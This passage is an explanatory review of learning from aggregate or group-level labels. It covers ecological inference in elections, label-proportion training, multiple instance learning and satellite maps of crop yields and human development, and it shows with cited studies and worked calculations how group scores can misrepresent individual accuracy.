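0.38 = 0.3F + 0.7H and 0.62 = 0.7F + 0.3H,

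where F and H are the fever rates of ill and healthy people. The only solution is F = 0.8 and H = 0.2, which is information about individuals derived entirely from totals.

The calculation divides by the difference between the two illness rates, so it becomes unstable when they are close. It also fails if the fever rate among ill people, or among healthy people, differs between the regions. If another virus raises the second region's fever rate to 67 percent, the same equations give F = 0.89 and H = 0.16, and fever looks like a better sign of the illness than it is.

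### Giving everyone the group average

Developers can also label every member with the group's average outcome, as AgroBench does with corn pixels. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, compare this *individual-level loss* with the *group-level loss*, which sets the average prediction against the average outcome. For squared error,

individual-level loss = group-level loss + variance of the predictions within groups.

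The individual-level loss therefore penalises a model for predicting any difference between members of the same group. This makes the model more stable but biases it towards predicting the same value for every member of a group.

Javanmard and colleagues calculate both effects for linear models with random groups and many independent, normally distributed features. ψ is the number of individuals per feature, and σ² is the variance of the noise when the variance of the signal is scaled to 1.

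| Training loss | Squared bias | Variance | Both, for k = 10 and ψ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-level | 0 | σ² / (ψ/k − 1) | 0 + 0.25σ² |
| Individual-level | (1 − 1/k)(1 + (2 − ψ)/(k(ψ − 1))) | σ² / (k(ψ − 1)) | 0.81 + 0.002σ² |

In the example, the individual-level loss gives better predictions only if the noise variance is more than about 3.3 times the signal variance.

With random groups of size k and plenty of data, the individual-level loss shrinks every weight in the model to 1/k of its true value. The predictions are much too close together but still rank individuals correctly. Geographic groups don't preserve this ranking because they shrink some weights more than others. If the features are uncorrelated, each weight is multiplied by the share of its feature's variance that lies between groups. Rainfall that varies only from county to county keeps its full weight, while a soil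 measure with 5 percent of its variance between counties keeps a twentieth. Labelling pixels with county averages therefore favours the features that most closely track location.

### From group averages to single fields

Linear models have another advantage. Suppose a field's yield is

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + e,

where the x's are features such as greenness and e is everything else. Averaging both sides over a county gives the same equation for the county averages, with the same weights. Researchers can therefore fit the weights to county averages and apply them to single fields, which is why some satellite yield maps use an index with a roughly linear relationship to yield. Curved relationships don't carry over like this, because the average of a square, for example, isn't the square of the average.

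Patrini, Nock and colleagues (2014) prove a related result for linear classifiers in *(Almost) No Label No Cry*. For many losses, a single statistic aggregated over all the labels is all that training needs from them. That statistic can't be computed directly from label proportions, so their algorithm estimates it.

The averaging argument only works if e has nothing to do with the features once it, too, is averaged by county. Call the average of e in a county u. For one feature, the slope fitted to county averages is

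b + Cov(u, x̄) / Var(x̄),

where x̄ is the county average of the feature. Suppose that within every county, a field yields 10 bushels more for each 0.1 of extra greenness. Three counties have average greenness of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, but the greener ones have worse soil, which costs them 0, 20 and 40 bushels respectively. If the first county averages 180 bushels, the others average 170 and 160. A straight line fits these three points perfectly, and it slopes down by 10 bushels per 0.1. The model has a group R² of 1.00 and ranks the fields in every county in exactly the wrong order.

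Kuriwaki and McCartan give a real example from the 1968 US presidential election, plotting county support in the Carolinas for George Wallace, a segregationist third-party candidate. In South Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes. In North Carolina, they gave him more, so a line fitted to the county figures would suggest that Black voters preferred him. But in an academic survey, only 0.3 percent of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for Wallace. The North Carolina line sloped upward because white support for Wallace was higher where more Black people lived.

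### The condition in ecological inference

Kuriwaki and McCartan state what has to be true for such a regression to work. Let X̄ be the share of a precinct's voters who are Black, and let B₁ and B₂ be a candidate's support among Black voters and all other voters there. The candidate's total share is exactly

Ȳ = B₁X̄ + B₂(1 − X̄).

Each precinct supplies one equation with two unknowns. To recover the average of each unknown across precincts, the analyst needs an assumption called *coarsening at random*. With B for the pair (B₁, B₂), N for the number of people in the precinct and Z for its other known characteristics, the condition is

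E[B | Z = z, X̄ = x, N = n] = E[B | Z = z] for every z, x and n.

Among precincts with the same characteristics Z, the expected support rate in each category of voters must not depend on a precinct's racial make-up or size. Support can still vary between precincts for other reasons. McCartan and Kuriwaki also give a stronger condition that may be easier to judge. It requires that people of the same category, in areas with the same Z, have the same expected outcome whichever area they live in. They point out that, without covariates, the assumption would mean that white voters in Seattle have the same preferences as white voters in a heavily Republican rural place in Georgia.

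If the condition holds, the expected vote share is a linear function of X̄ for any fixed Z. The crop example assumed this linearity about yields, but here it follows from the averaging. The analyst fits the line, allowing its intercept and slope to change with Z, and reads off its value at X̄ = 1 for each precinct. The average of these values, weighted by the number of Black voters in each precinct, estimates those voters' overall support for the candidate.

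Adding covariates makes the condition more believable but can leave too little of the variation that the regression needs. For the 1968 election, Kuriwaki and McCartan consider controlling for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860, since White voters in counties with similar histories may well have had similar views of Wallace. But that share predicts the Black share in 1968 so closely that little variation would remain, and the estimates would be very unstable.

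Even when its assumptions hold, the method gives only average outcomes for broad categories of people. It doesn't determine the two support rates in any single precinct or how any one person voted. Machine-learning models usually have many features for each individual and lack only the individual outcomes. McCartan and Kuriwaki note that results on what can be identified in that setting remain limited.

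### What group data can and cannot confirm

Some of these assumptions are easy to check. The group shares show how pure the groups are, and comparing them with a model's average predictions shows whether the model has the right rate overall and in each region. The spread of the shares also helps test whether the grouping was random. If random groups of 100 come from a population that is half positive, their shares should have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A much larger spread rules out random grouping, as do average features that differ between groups by more than chance allows. A spread near 5 points is weaker evidence that the grouping was random, because regional differences of 0.1 percentage points would barely affect it but are enough to bias EasyLLP's labels by 0.1.

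Coarsening at random implies the straight line, which can be tested. McCartan and Kuriwaki propose a test that looks for curvature in X̄ after allowing for Z, but they warn that it can have little power and that a rejection doesn't show how large the bias is. If there are many precincts and an estimate is impossible given the totals, such as a negative support rate, the assumption has probably also failed, though with few precincts chance can produce such an estimate.

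For most purposes, McCartan and Kuriwaki recommend asking how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the answer. They apply this to air pollution in about 32,000 US postal areas. They estimate that among people in households earning under $20,000, non-white residents breathe air with 2 micrograms per cubic metre more fine particles than white residents do. An omitted factor as strong as education, poverty or population density probably wouldn't reverse this finding, but one as strong as geographic location easily could.

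No test on group data can settle the central question, whether people's behaviour depends on the make-up of their area. Suppose a candidate's share in every precinct is 20 percent plus 0.6 times the percentage of Black voters. One possible explanation is that 80 percent of Black voters and 20 percent of all others support the candidate everywhere, in which case coarsening at random holds. Another is that Black and other voters in the same precinct support the candidate at the same rate, which is higher where more Black people live. Kuriwaki and McCartan describe this as the *neighborhood model*, which dates from 1991. In a precinct that is half Black, support would be 50 percent in both groups under the neighborhood model, instead of 80 percent among Black voters and 20 percent among others. Both explanations predict the same total in every precinct, so even an unlimited number of precincts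 couldn't show which is right.

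## Experiments in which individual labels were hidden during training

Precinct totals don't show how each person voted, but researchers can run tests on datasets where they know every individual's label. They sort the individuals into groups and train a model on only the group totals. They then score the model on the hidden individual labels. This lets them compare the individual score with the group score used as its substitute, and see how both change with group size or training method.

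In most of these experiments, researchers shuffle the individuals and divide them into equal groups, so the groups differ only by chance. Counties, by contrast, differ in soil and rainfall, and precincts in wealth and history. With random groups, a model can't use location as a shortcut, and regional factors can't distort what it learns. The totals are also exact, unlike a county yield estimated from a survey. Good results on random groups are therefore only weak evidence that a method would work on counties or precincts.

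### Choosing a model by its group error

Tsai and Lin (2019), in *Learning from Label Proportions with Consistency Regularization*, directly tested whether group error can serve as a surrogate metric. They trained image classifiers on SVHN (photographed house-number digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs from 10 and 100 classes). They held back a tenth of the groups, then correlated the classifiers' errors on those groups with their error rates on individual test images.

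Tsai and Lin calculated group error in four ways. A *soft* error averages the probabilities that the model gives each class, while a *hard* error assigns each image to its most likely class and counts the images in each class. For each version, they compared predicted with true class shares using both the sum of absolute differences (L1) and KL divergence, which heavily penalises a predicted share near zero for a class that is present. They did this for random groups and for groups of similar-looking images formed by K-means clustering.

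| Correlation with individual error | Hard L1 | Soft L1 | Hard KL | Soft KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, random groups | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| SVHN, clustered groups | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, random groups | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.18 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, clustered groups | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100, random groups | 0.81 | −0.50 | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, clustered groups | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

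Only hard L1 error correlated fairly strongly with individual error in every row, and Tsai and Lin recommend it for choosing settings when no individual labels are available. The other three measures were unreliable. For example, with soft L1 error on random CIFAR-100 groups, classifiers with lower group error tended to make more mistakes on individual images.

Counting whole images probably helps because it exposes a classifier that gives every image the same probabilities. Suppose a group has equal numbers of images from ten classes, and the classifier gives every image a probability slightly above 10 percent for one class and slightly below 10 percent for the others. Its soft L1 error is almost zero, but its hard L1 error is 1.8 out of a possible 2 because it assigns every image to the same class.

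Even hard L1 error stays the same when two items in a group swap predictions, and a correlation of 0.8 can still lead to the wrong choice between close candidates. On random SVHN groups, accuracy ranged from 11 to 96 percent depending on the method and group size, so the near-perfect correlation there may mostly reflect the gap between classifiers that worked and those that failed.

Tsai and Lin also advise against using group error to decide when to stop training. They calculated the correlations only for fully trained classifiers, so they don't know whether group error tracks individual error during training. In a simulation by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, group loss kept falling while individual loss rose, which suggests it may not.

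### Larger groups, fewer totals

*Learning from Label Proportions* (Havaldar, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared training methods on random groups of 8 to 2,048 members. In one task, models had to pick out ships, which make up 10 percent of the images in CIFAR-10. The score was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random ship above a random image of something else. Guessing scores 50 percent, and a model trained on individual labels scored 95.1 percent.

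| AUROC (%) by group size | 8 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion matching (DLLP) | 93.9 | 88.6 | 79.6 | 57.2 |
| Training on combinations of groups (GenBags) | 92.4 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 60.4 |
| Stand-in labels (EasyLLP) | 85.5 | 65.3 | 61.6 | 52.3 |
| Noisy-label correction (LLP-FC) | failed | 80.6 | 75.6 | 63.8 |
| Tsai and Lin's method (LLP-VAT) | 90.1 | 64.8 | out of memory | out of memory |
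| Belief propagation, two rounds | 93.6 | 88.3 | 84.3 | 71.2 |

Tsai and Lin's method adds a penalty to proportion matching when a small change to an image changes the prediction. The last row is Havaldar and colleagues' method, which gives every image a provisional label. It looks for labels that roughly add up to the known total in each group and that agree for images with similar features. Belief propagation finds these labels by repeatedly passing estimates between linked images. A neural network then trains on the labels, and its internal representation of the images provides new similarity links for a second round.

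Every method did worse with larger groups, but group size wasn't the only cause. The number of training images stayed the same, so the number of group totals fell from about 5,600 to about 20. Random groups of 2,048 images also contain nearly the same share of ships, 10 percent give or take 0.7 percentage points. A crop researcher may have thousands of pixels in each county but also hundreds of counties with very different yields, so these results don't directly give a limit on county size.

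Twenty group totals can be enough to train a useful model. On Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, belief propagation reached an AUROC of about 85 with groups of 2,048, compared with 90.3 for training on individual labels. Much of the information comes from the assumption that similar individuals have the same label. When Havaldar and colleagues kept only a tenth of the similarity links on a bank-marketing dataset, performance dropped by around 18 percent.

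They also chose every method's settings by its AUROC on a validation set, and calculating AUROC requires individual labels. For the ship task, that set had 5,000 labelled images, while training on the largest groups used about 20 totals. Someone with only totals couldn't choose settings this way and might get worse results.

### Over-smoothing

*Learning from Label Proportions via Proportional Value Classification* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the decline to proportion matching itself. Neural networks trained this way often give similar probabilities to every member of a group, which the paper calls *over-smoothing*. The average can match the known share even when the network doesn't distinguish between members, so the training loss does little to correct this.

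LLP-PVC, the proposed remedy, uses the probability of the exact count instead of the average. Suppose a group has two members, one of them positive. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has the right average, and so does a model that gives 1 to one member and 0 to the other. But if the two labels are independent, the chance of exactly one positive is 50 percent under the first model and 100 percent under the second. Training on the count therefore favours the second model. In a group of 100 with 50 positives, the corresponding chances are 8 percent and 100 percent.

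For a group of k members with predicted probabilities f₁, …, fₖ, the chance of exactly t positives is the coefficient of zᵗ in

(1 − f₁ + f₁z)(1 − f₂ + f₂z) … (1 − fₖ + fₖz).

Multiplying this out term by term would be slow for a large group, so Ma and colleagues use the fast Fourier transform. For more than two classes, they repeat the calculation for each class against all the others.

The LLP-PVC paper proves that the full set of count probabilities determines the list of predictions in a group, but not which member gets which prediction. In the two-member example, giving 1 to the wrong person earns the same score as giving it to the right one. LLP-PVC therefore removes the reward for bland predictions, but the network still has to learn who is positive by comparing groups.

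On CIFAR-10, where random guessing is right 10 percent of the time, LLP-PVC helped a great deal up to groups of 256.

| Accuracy (%) by size of random group | 4 | 32 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion matching | 82.0 | 68.5 | 49.2 | 35.2 | 21.2 | 9.8 |
| LLP-PVC | 84.3 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 28.5 | 12.9 |

The gain was even larger on K-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, where accuracy with groups of 128 rose from 28.3 to 96.4 percent. The same totals contained enough information for far better predictions, so over-smoothing was a flaw of the training method, at least at these group sizes. The collapse at group sizes of 512 and above shows that the remedy has limits. The CIFAR-10 networks also had an advantage because Ma and colleagues started with networks already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

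### Groups with similar members

Ma and colleagues also tested groups that were not fully random. They clustered similar images, then built each group from a different mix of clusters. The results for groups of 128 depended heavily on the method.

| Accuracy (%) | K-MNIST, random | K-MNIST, clustered | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion matching | 28.3 | 72.5 | 49.2 | 58.7 |
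| EasyLLP | 48.6 | 10.0 | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| LLP-PVC | 96.4 | 96.1 | 76.0 | 78.4 |

EasyLLP, which needs random groups, fell to chance accuracy on K-MNIST. Its accuracy was already only 32 percent with clustered groups of four, compared with 73 percent with random groups.

Proportion matching improved on clustered groups, probably because their class shares differ more and so provide more information. Tsai and Lin found less consistent results when they made each cluster its own group. With about 3,120 groups of CIFAR-10 images, proportion matching was 74 percent accurate on clustered groups and 89 percent on random ones. With 195 groups of CIFAR-100 images, its accuracy was 7.8 percent on clustered groups and 2.8 percent on random ones.

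Clustering makes groups unequal, as geography does, but it cannot reproduce the harder problem of the same input having different labels in different groups. In the earlier crop example, the same greenness meant a lower yield in counties with worse soil, whereas a handwritten character has the same label however the images are grouped.

### Low group scores with good individual predictions

A group score can also make a useful model look poor. *Weak to Strong Learning from Aggregate Labels* (Makhija and Saket, 2024) counts a model as right about a group only if it predicts the exact number of positives. Makhija and Saket divided heart-disease records into groups of five patients and merged these into larger groups of about 25 on average. A linear model trained on the larger groups predicted the exact count for 24 percent of them and for 55 percent of the groups of five, but it was right about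 80 percent of individual test patients.

Arithmetic explains most of this gap. Suppose a model is wrong about 20 percent of patients, with false alarms and missed cases equally likely. In a group of 25 it makes about five mistakes, and the count is exactly right only if there are as many false alarms as missed cases, which happens about 18 percent of the time. A count that is off by one also lowers the score as much as a count that is off by ten.

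The result was more extreme on the Adult census data, where groups averaged about 375 people. The model predicted the exact number of people earning more than $50,000 in only 0.044 percent of groups, but it classified about 82 percent of individuals correctly. If its errors had been evenly balanced, it should have matched about 5 percent of the counts, so they probably leaned in one direction. The 82 percent is also only slightly better than the 76 percent or so that a model would score by predicting that everyone earns $50,000 or less. The heart-disease patients are split more evenly between the two classes, so 80 percent is a better result there.

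Makhija and Saket prove that a modest exact-match score on large groups can imply a high one on small groups. If a model miscounts many small groups, its errors rarely cancel exactly when random small groups are merged. A model that gets a fair share of the large counts right must therefore get nearly all the small ones right. The theorem doesn't extend to individuals, because errors can also cancel within a small group. In their experiments, they trained each model until its performance on the individual test set levelled off, so individual labels influenced these results too.

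### When one positive member is enough

Under the one-positive rule of multiple instance learning, some individual errors greatly reduce group accuracy and others don't affect it. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) gives an example where a model misclassifies 1 percent of the members of every negative group. If each group has 100 members, the model makes one false alarm per group. It classifies 99 percent of these members correctly but calls every negative group positive, so its accuracy on negative groups is 0 percent.

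Most errors within a positive group don't affect whether the group is labeled correctly. Suppose 10 of 100 members are positive. A model that finds only one of them still labels the group correctly. So does a model that flags all 100, or one that misses all 10 and flags a single negative member.

Together, these effects can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose half the groups are positive, each with 10 positives among its 100 members. One model makes no mistakes in positive groups but wrongly flags one member of each negative group. The other has learned to recognise positive groups from something all their members share, such as the laboratory that produced the samples, and flags every member of those groups and no one else.

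| | One false alarm per negative group | Recognises the group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on groups | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy on individuals | 99.5% | 55% |

The effect of false alarms on group accuracy depends on how they are distributed. If each member of a negative group had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 37 percent of groups of 100 would have none, so accuracy on negative groups would be about 37 percent. If the same number of false alarms were concentrated in 1 percent of the groups, accuracy would be 99 percent.

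Carbonneau and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which the best method for classifying groups was rarely the best for classifying individuals. In one study, the best group classifier was average at classifying individuals on some datasets and the worst on others. Carbonneau and colleagues also note that few benchmark datasets had individual labels, which made such failures hard to notice.

### Finding objects from image labels

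An image with a single label is also a group, whose members are its patches. In *weakly supervised object localisation*, a model learns from image labels such as "duck" and must then locate the duck in the image. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe et al., 2020) argues that this task is ill-posed when only image labels are available. If most duck photographs show water and few other photographs do, a patch of water may be better evidence of a duck than a patch showing the duck's feet. A model can then label every image correctly while misidentifying which patches belong to the duck.

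More recent classifiers still have this problem, although they contain much information about location. Many of them calculate a set of features for each cell of a coarse grid, average the features over the image and apply a final linear layer. Because the layer is linear, the image's score for a class equals the average of the scores that the cells would get separately. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) uses this equality to calculate a prediction for every cell from an already trained classifier, then compares the predictions with boxes that people drew around the objects.

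Each of the five ImageNet classifiers in the study predicted the correct class in at least one cell of the object in about 94 percent of images, but this is a lenient test. Accuracy over all object cells varied much more, and image accuracy predicted it poorly. ConvNeXt correctly classified 83.7 percent of images and 58.3 percent of object cells, while Swin correctly classified 83.1 percent of images and 75.2 percent of object cells.

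Swin scored higher on object cells, but it also predicted the object's class somewhere in the background in 89 percent of images, compared with 55 percent for ConvNeXt. When Karjauv covered the object, Swin still did so in 36 percent of images, so the surroundings alone were sometimes enough to produce the prediction. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it separates objects from backgrounds better.

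Image scores can also understate what a model recognises. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the five models classified 4 to 23 percent of images correctly, but predicted the correct class in at least one cell in 31 to 57 percent. Averaging across cells can hide a small object that the model has recognised, though some of these correct predictions may be luck because each cell is another chance to be right.

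Karjauv also ran a controlled experiment with synthetic images, each showing three to five different shapes but labelled with only one of them, chosen at random. The image doesn't show which shape was chosen, so even a model that recognises every shape would match only about 26 percent of labels on average. Two networks had nearly the same image scores, both close to that figure, but one assigned 94 percent of the cells containing shapes to a visible shape's class, and the other only 63 percent.

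Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model that learns from one label per X-ray may detect the drain instead of the disease. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab et al., 2022) reports that models relied less on such features when the training labels also indicated where in the image the disease was. Karjauv's results on covered objects suggest that reliance on context remains a problem for classifiers trained on image labels.

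### Hidden labels that return during tuning

Choe and colleagues also criticised object localisation research because methods that supposedly learned from image labels alone had used location labels to choose their settings. When they limited this tuning to a small separate set of images, the five newest methods they tested were not much better than a technique from 2016. None of the methods did as well as a model trained on that set's location labels.

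Developers have the same problem in *positive-unlabelled learning*, where they have some known positives and many individuals with unknown labels. A hospital might know which patients have a diagnosis but not which of the others are healthy. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe that many researchers tuned their methods on validation sets with known negatives, which users of those methods wouldn't have.

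They recommend surrogate metrics that need no negatives. One is *proxy accuracy*. If π is the share of positives in the population and the unlabelled individuals are a random sample from it, then

proxy accuracy = 2π × (share of known positives that the model calls positive) + (share of unlabelled individuals that it calls negative).

The expected value of proxy accuracy is the true accuracy plus π. Since π is the same for every model, proxy accuracy ranks models correctly given enough data, while group error does so only under much stronger assumptions. However, proxy accuracy requires a good estimate of π.

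Wang and colleagues tested 17 algorithms, choosing settings once by proxy accuracy and once with the true labels. In one CIFAR-10 task, nearly all lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy when tuned with the proxy. The exception was Holistic-PU, which fell from 82 percent with true labels to 50 percent with the proxy because the chosen model classified almost every image as positive.

The proxy also has to match the intended use. Wang and colleagues tuned an algorithm called VPU with another proxy, which estimates how well a model ranks positives above negatives. The chosen model ranked images as well as the one tuned with true labels, with an AUROC of 93 percent for both. But its yes-or-no answers were right only 66 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the other model, because good ranking doesn't guarantee a good cutoff between yes and no.

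## Maps trained on regional statistics and checked against finer measurements

Testing whether a model trained on real counties or provinces can distinguish places within them requires measurements of those places. Most maps have no such measurements, but a few research teams have found them for some countries or some fields.

### Human development in provinces

The Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and income into a score between 0 and 1. The United Nations Development Programme publishes it only for whole countries, but other researchers have estimated it for about 1,700 provinces. In *Global high-resolution estimates of the UN Human Development Index using satellite imagery*, Sherman, Proctor and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the provincial figures and used it to estimate the HDI of 61,530 municipalities.

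The researchers divided the world's land into squares about a kilometre across. They used 4,000 numbers to summarise the colours and textures in daytime satellite images of each square, and 21 more to describe its brightness at night. They then averaged these numbers over each province and fitted a linear model to the provincial Human Development Index (HDI). As with yields averaged over a county, weights fitted to provinces can then be applied to smaller areas.

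HDI varies far more between countries than between provinces of the same country. Sherman and colleagues therefore trained the model to predict how far each province lies above or below its country's average, then added the known average back, a method they call *mean-anchoring*. The anchored predictions have an R² of 0.96 across the world's provinces. R² falls to 0.52 when the researchers subtract each country's average from both the predictions and the outcomes. In both cases the model had not trained on any province of the country it was predicting, although anchoring supplied that country's average.

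These two scores show how much of the 0.96 comes from the country averages. Let w be the share of the variance in provincial HDI that lies within countries. If anchoring gets every country's average right, all the remaining error lies within countries, where the model leaves 48 percent of the variance unexplained:

1 − 0.96 = w(1 − 0.52), so w = 0.04 / 0.48 ≈ 0.083.

A list of country averages, without any images, would leave only this 8.3 percent unexplained, so its R² would be about 0.92. Using images raises R² to 0.96. This removes about half of the remaining error, a real improvement but much smaller than 0.96 might suggest.

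*Global High-Resolution Estimates of the United Nations Human Development Index* (Sherman, Proctor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports the same anchored score but an R² of only 0.46 within countries. These two scores imply that the country averages alone would have an R² of about 0.93. A model trained directly on provincial values, without anchoring, scored 0.79. By overall R², the country averages would beat this satellite model, even though they give every province in a country the same value.

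The 2026 study also has separate models for the parts of the index. The last column below shows the same calculation for each, assuming that the researchers anchored these predictions too.

| Outcome | R² across all provinces | R² within countries | Implied R² of country averages alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDI | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Income per person | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Average years of schooling | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
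| Expected years of schooling | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Life expectancy | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

The life expectancy model has a higher overall score (0.92) than the expected schooling model, but it explains only 5 percent of the variation within countries, compared with 27 percent for the schooling model. Nearly all of its overall score comes from the country averages. Sherman and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring accounts for a large part of the overall scores, so they prefer the within-country scores.

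### Checks below the province

Even a within-country score measures accuracy on whole provinces, the units the model was trained on. No worldwide municipal HDI data exist to test the finer estimates, so Sherman and colleagues made three partial checks.

First, they compared their estimates with municipal HDI figures for Mexico, Brazil and Indonesia. Second, they trained a model on provincial averages of a household wealth index and tested it on 51,996 survey clusters in 41 countries. A cluster covers about 180 square kilometres, compared with about 2,000 for a municipality. Third, they trained a model to predict provinces' night-time brightness from daytime images alone, then tested it on municipalities. Satellites measure night lights everywhere, so this check covers the whole world.

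| Outcome and units tested | Overall R² | R² within provinces |
|---|---|---|
| HDI, Mexican municipalities | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| HDI, Brazilian municipalities | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| HDI, Indonesian municipalities | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Wealth, survey clusters | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Night lights, municipalities | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All five within-province scores are above zero, so the models learned something about differences inside the provinces. If the values are roughly normally distributed, an R² of 0.20 means the model puts at least 65 percent of pairs from the same province in the right order, and 0.53 means at least 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

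The overall scores are again a poor guide to performance within provinces. Brazil's overall score is slightly higher than Mexico's, but its within-province score is lower. For the HDI and wealth checks, the researchers anchored the estimates to known provincial averages, which account for much of the overall score. For wealth, the provincial averages alone give an R² of about 0.48, using the same calculation as for countries above.

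Some of the error may come from the comparison data. The satellite images are from 2019, but the Mexican and Brazilian figures are from 2010. Indonesia's figures are from the same year as the images, which may help explain its better score. The official figures also use substitutes for some parts of the index, such as child survival in place of life expectancy in Mexico.

The estimates also vary too little. In Mexico their standard deviation is about half that of the census figures, so the model understates how far behind the poorest municipalities are. An aid programme that used a fixed HDI cutoff could miss some of these municipalities even if the model ranked them correctly.

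Sherman and colleagues simulated a programme that tries to reach the tenth of Mexicans with the lowest HDI by giving aid to everyone in selected areas. Choosing whole provinces reached 32.3 percent of the intended people. Choosing municipalities with the satellite estimates reached 43.7 percent, a clear gain, though more than half would still miss out. The researchers had only municipal averages and generated the individuals by assuming a spread around each one, so the simulation doesn't test the estimates on real individuals.

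News coverage has treated the municipal estimates as measurements. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Mexican town of Arcelia has an official score of 0.714 but a satellite score of 0.617, and that 58 percent of the world's population is in the wrong development tier. In the study, 58 percent is instead the share of people who moved to a different fifth of their country's population, ranked by HDI, when Sherman and colleagues replaced provincial figures with municipal estimates.

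Some of those changes must come from errors in the municipal estimates, which explain only 20 to 53 percent of the variation within provinces where anyone has checked. Others arise because the study put the whole population of any country without provincial data in the middle fifth. Partly as a result, that fifth holds 33 percent of the global population in the provincial figures, so at least 13 percent of the world's people would have to move for each fifth to hold 20 percent.

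### Crop yields below the region

Official crop statistics sometimes cover smaller areas than the regions used for training, so predictions can be checked at that finer level. *A weakly supervised framework for high-resolution crop yield forecasts* trained on regional yields of soft wheat and potatoes in five European countries and tested on sub-regions.

In Brazil, researchers adapted a model of US soybean yields using state-level Brazilian yields. The University of Illinois' *New AI Method Advances Prediction of Brazil's National Soybean Yield* reports that R² on municipal yields was double that of conventional methods, even without municipal yields in training. According to Seed World's *Brazil at the Forefront of AI-Driven Soybean Yield Prediction* (2026), the approach raised performance from 50 to 78 percent of what models trained on detailed local yields achieve. These figures are encouraging,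 but they are for municipalities and don't show whether the model can compare two farms within one. The results also depend on knowledge from the US model, not only on the Brazilian state averages.

The model in *FARM* (Nejadshamsi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) predicts canola yields within fields in the Canadian Prairies, for pixels 30 metres across. It adapts Prithvi-EO-2.0, a large general-purpose model that IBM and NASA trained on satellite images from around the world.

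Nejadshamsi and colleagues interpolated county yields to give every pixel a label, so the labels change smoothly from one county to the next. The model's R² was 0.81 on years held out of training. But an interpolated label depends only on a pixel's location and the year. It can't reflect a wet corner of a field or a strip of poor soil, so a model can score well without detecting either. The model also takes location as an input, which could make the smooth pattern easier to reproduce. Nejadshamsi and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are not true measurements of yield at a point.

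They then tested the model on yields that combine harvesters had recorded every ten metres in a limited number of fields. Without further training, its R² fell to 0.51, and its typical error rose from 0.44 to 0.92 in standardised units. That is still a substantial score for a model trained only on interpolated county yields. However, the test pools pixels from different fields and from seasons between 2013 and 2024, so much of the 0.51 could come from predicting which fields and years had higher yields. The paper does not report a separate score for differences within a field.

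In two further experiments, the researchers trained on the yields measured by harvesters, once starting from the county-based model and once without the county stage.

| Test on measured yields | RMSE | R² | Implied variance of yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| County training only | 0.921 | 0.508 | 1.72 |
| County training, then measured yields | 0.628 | 0.768 | 1.70 |
| Measured yields only | 0.557 | 0.675 | 0.95 |

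The model with county training has the higher R², but the model without it has the lower root mean squared error (RMSE). This can't happen on the same test data in the same units, because a smaller squared error always gives a higher R². The last column shows the variance implied by each pair of scores. The third variance is little more than half of either of the other two, so the third experiment must have used different test pixels or a different scale.

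The R² values are still comparable if only the scale changed, in which case county training helped. If the pixels changed, neither measure shows whether it helped. The third experiment also used a different loss function and additional changes to the training images, so the county stage wasn't the only difference. Nejadshamsi and colleagues conclude from the R² values that pretraining on county yields helps when measured yields are scarce. That may be right, but testing it requires comparing models with and without county pretraining on the same fields, with the training method otherwise unchanged.

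### Scores for fields and for pixels

Najjar, Miranda and colleagues (2024) show in *Explainability of Sub-Field Level Crop Yield Prediction using Remote Sensing* how much a pooled pixel score can hide. They had harvester maps for 1,061 fields in Argentina, Uruguay and Germany and trained their models directly on pixel yields. They kept all the pixels of a field together in either the training or the test set. They scored the same predictions both pixel by pixel and after averaging them over each field.

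Scores were better for field averages than for individual pixels in every experiment. But the pixel score pools all the fields, so it doesn't measure only skill within fields.

If all fields are the same size, the published figures allow a rough separation, because squared error and variance split between and within fields as they did for regions. For soybeans in Uruguay, the pixel RMSE of 1.22 and R² of 0.41 imply a squared error of 1.49 and a variance of 2.52. The field RMSE of 0.53 and R² of 0.75 imply 0.28 and 1.12. Subtracting leaves an error of 1.21 on a variance of 1.40, so

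R² within fields ≈ 1 − 1.21 / 1.40 ≈ 0.14.

The table gives the published scores for models that used every available satellite image, with the estimates in the last column.

| Crop and country | R² on field averages | R² on pixels | R² within fields (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean, Argentina | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| Soybean, Uruguay | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.1 |
| Wheat, Germany | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
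| Rapeseed, Germany | 0.67 | 0.38 | −0.2 |

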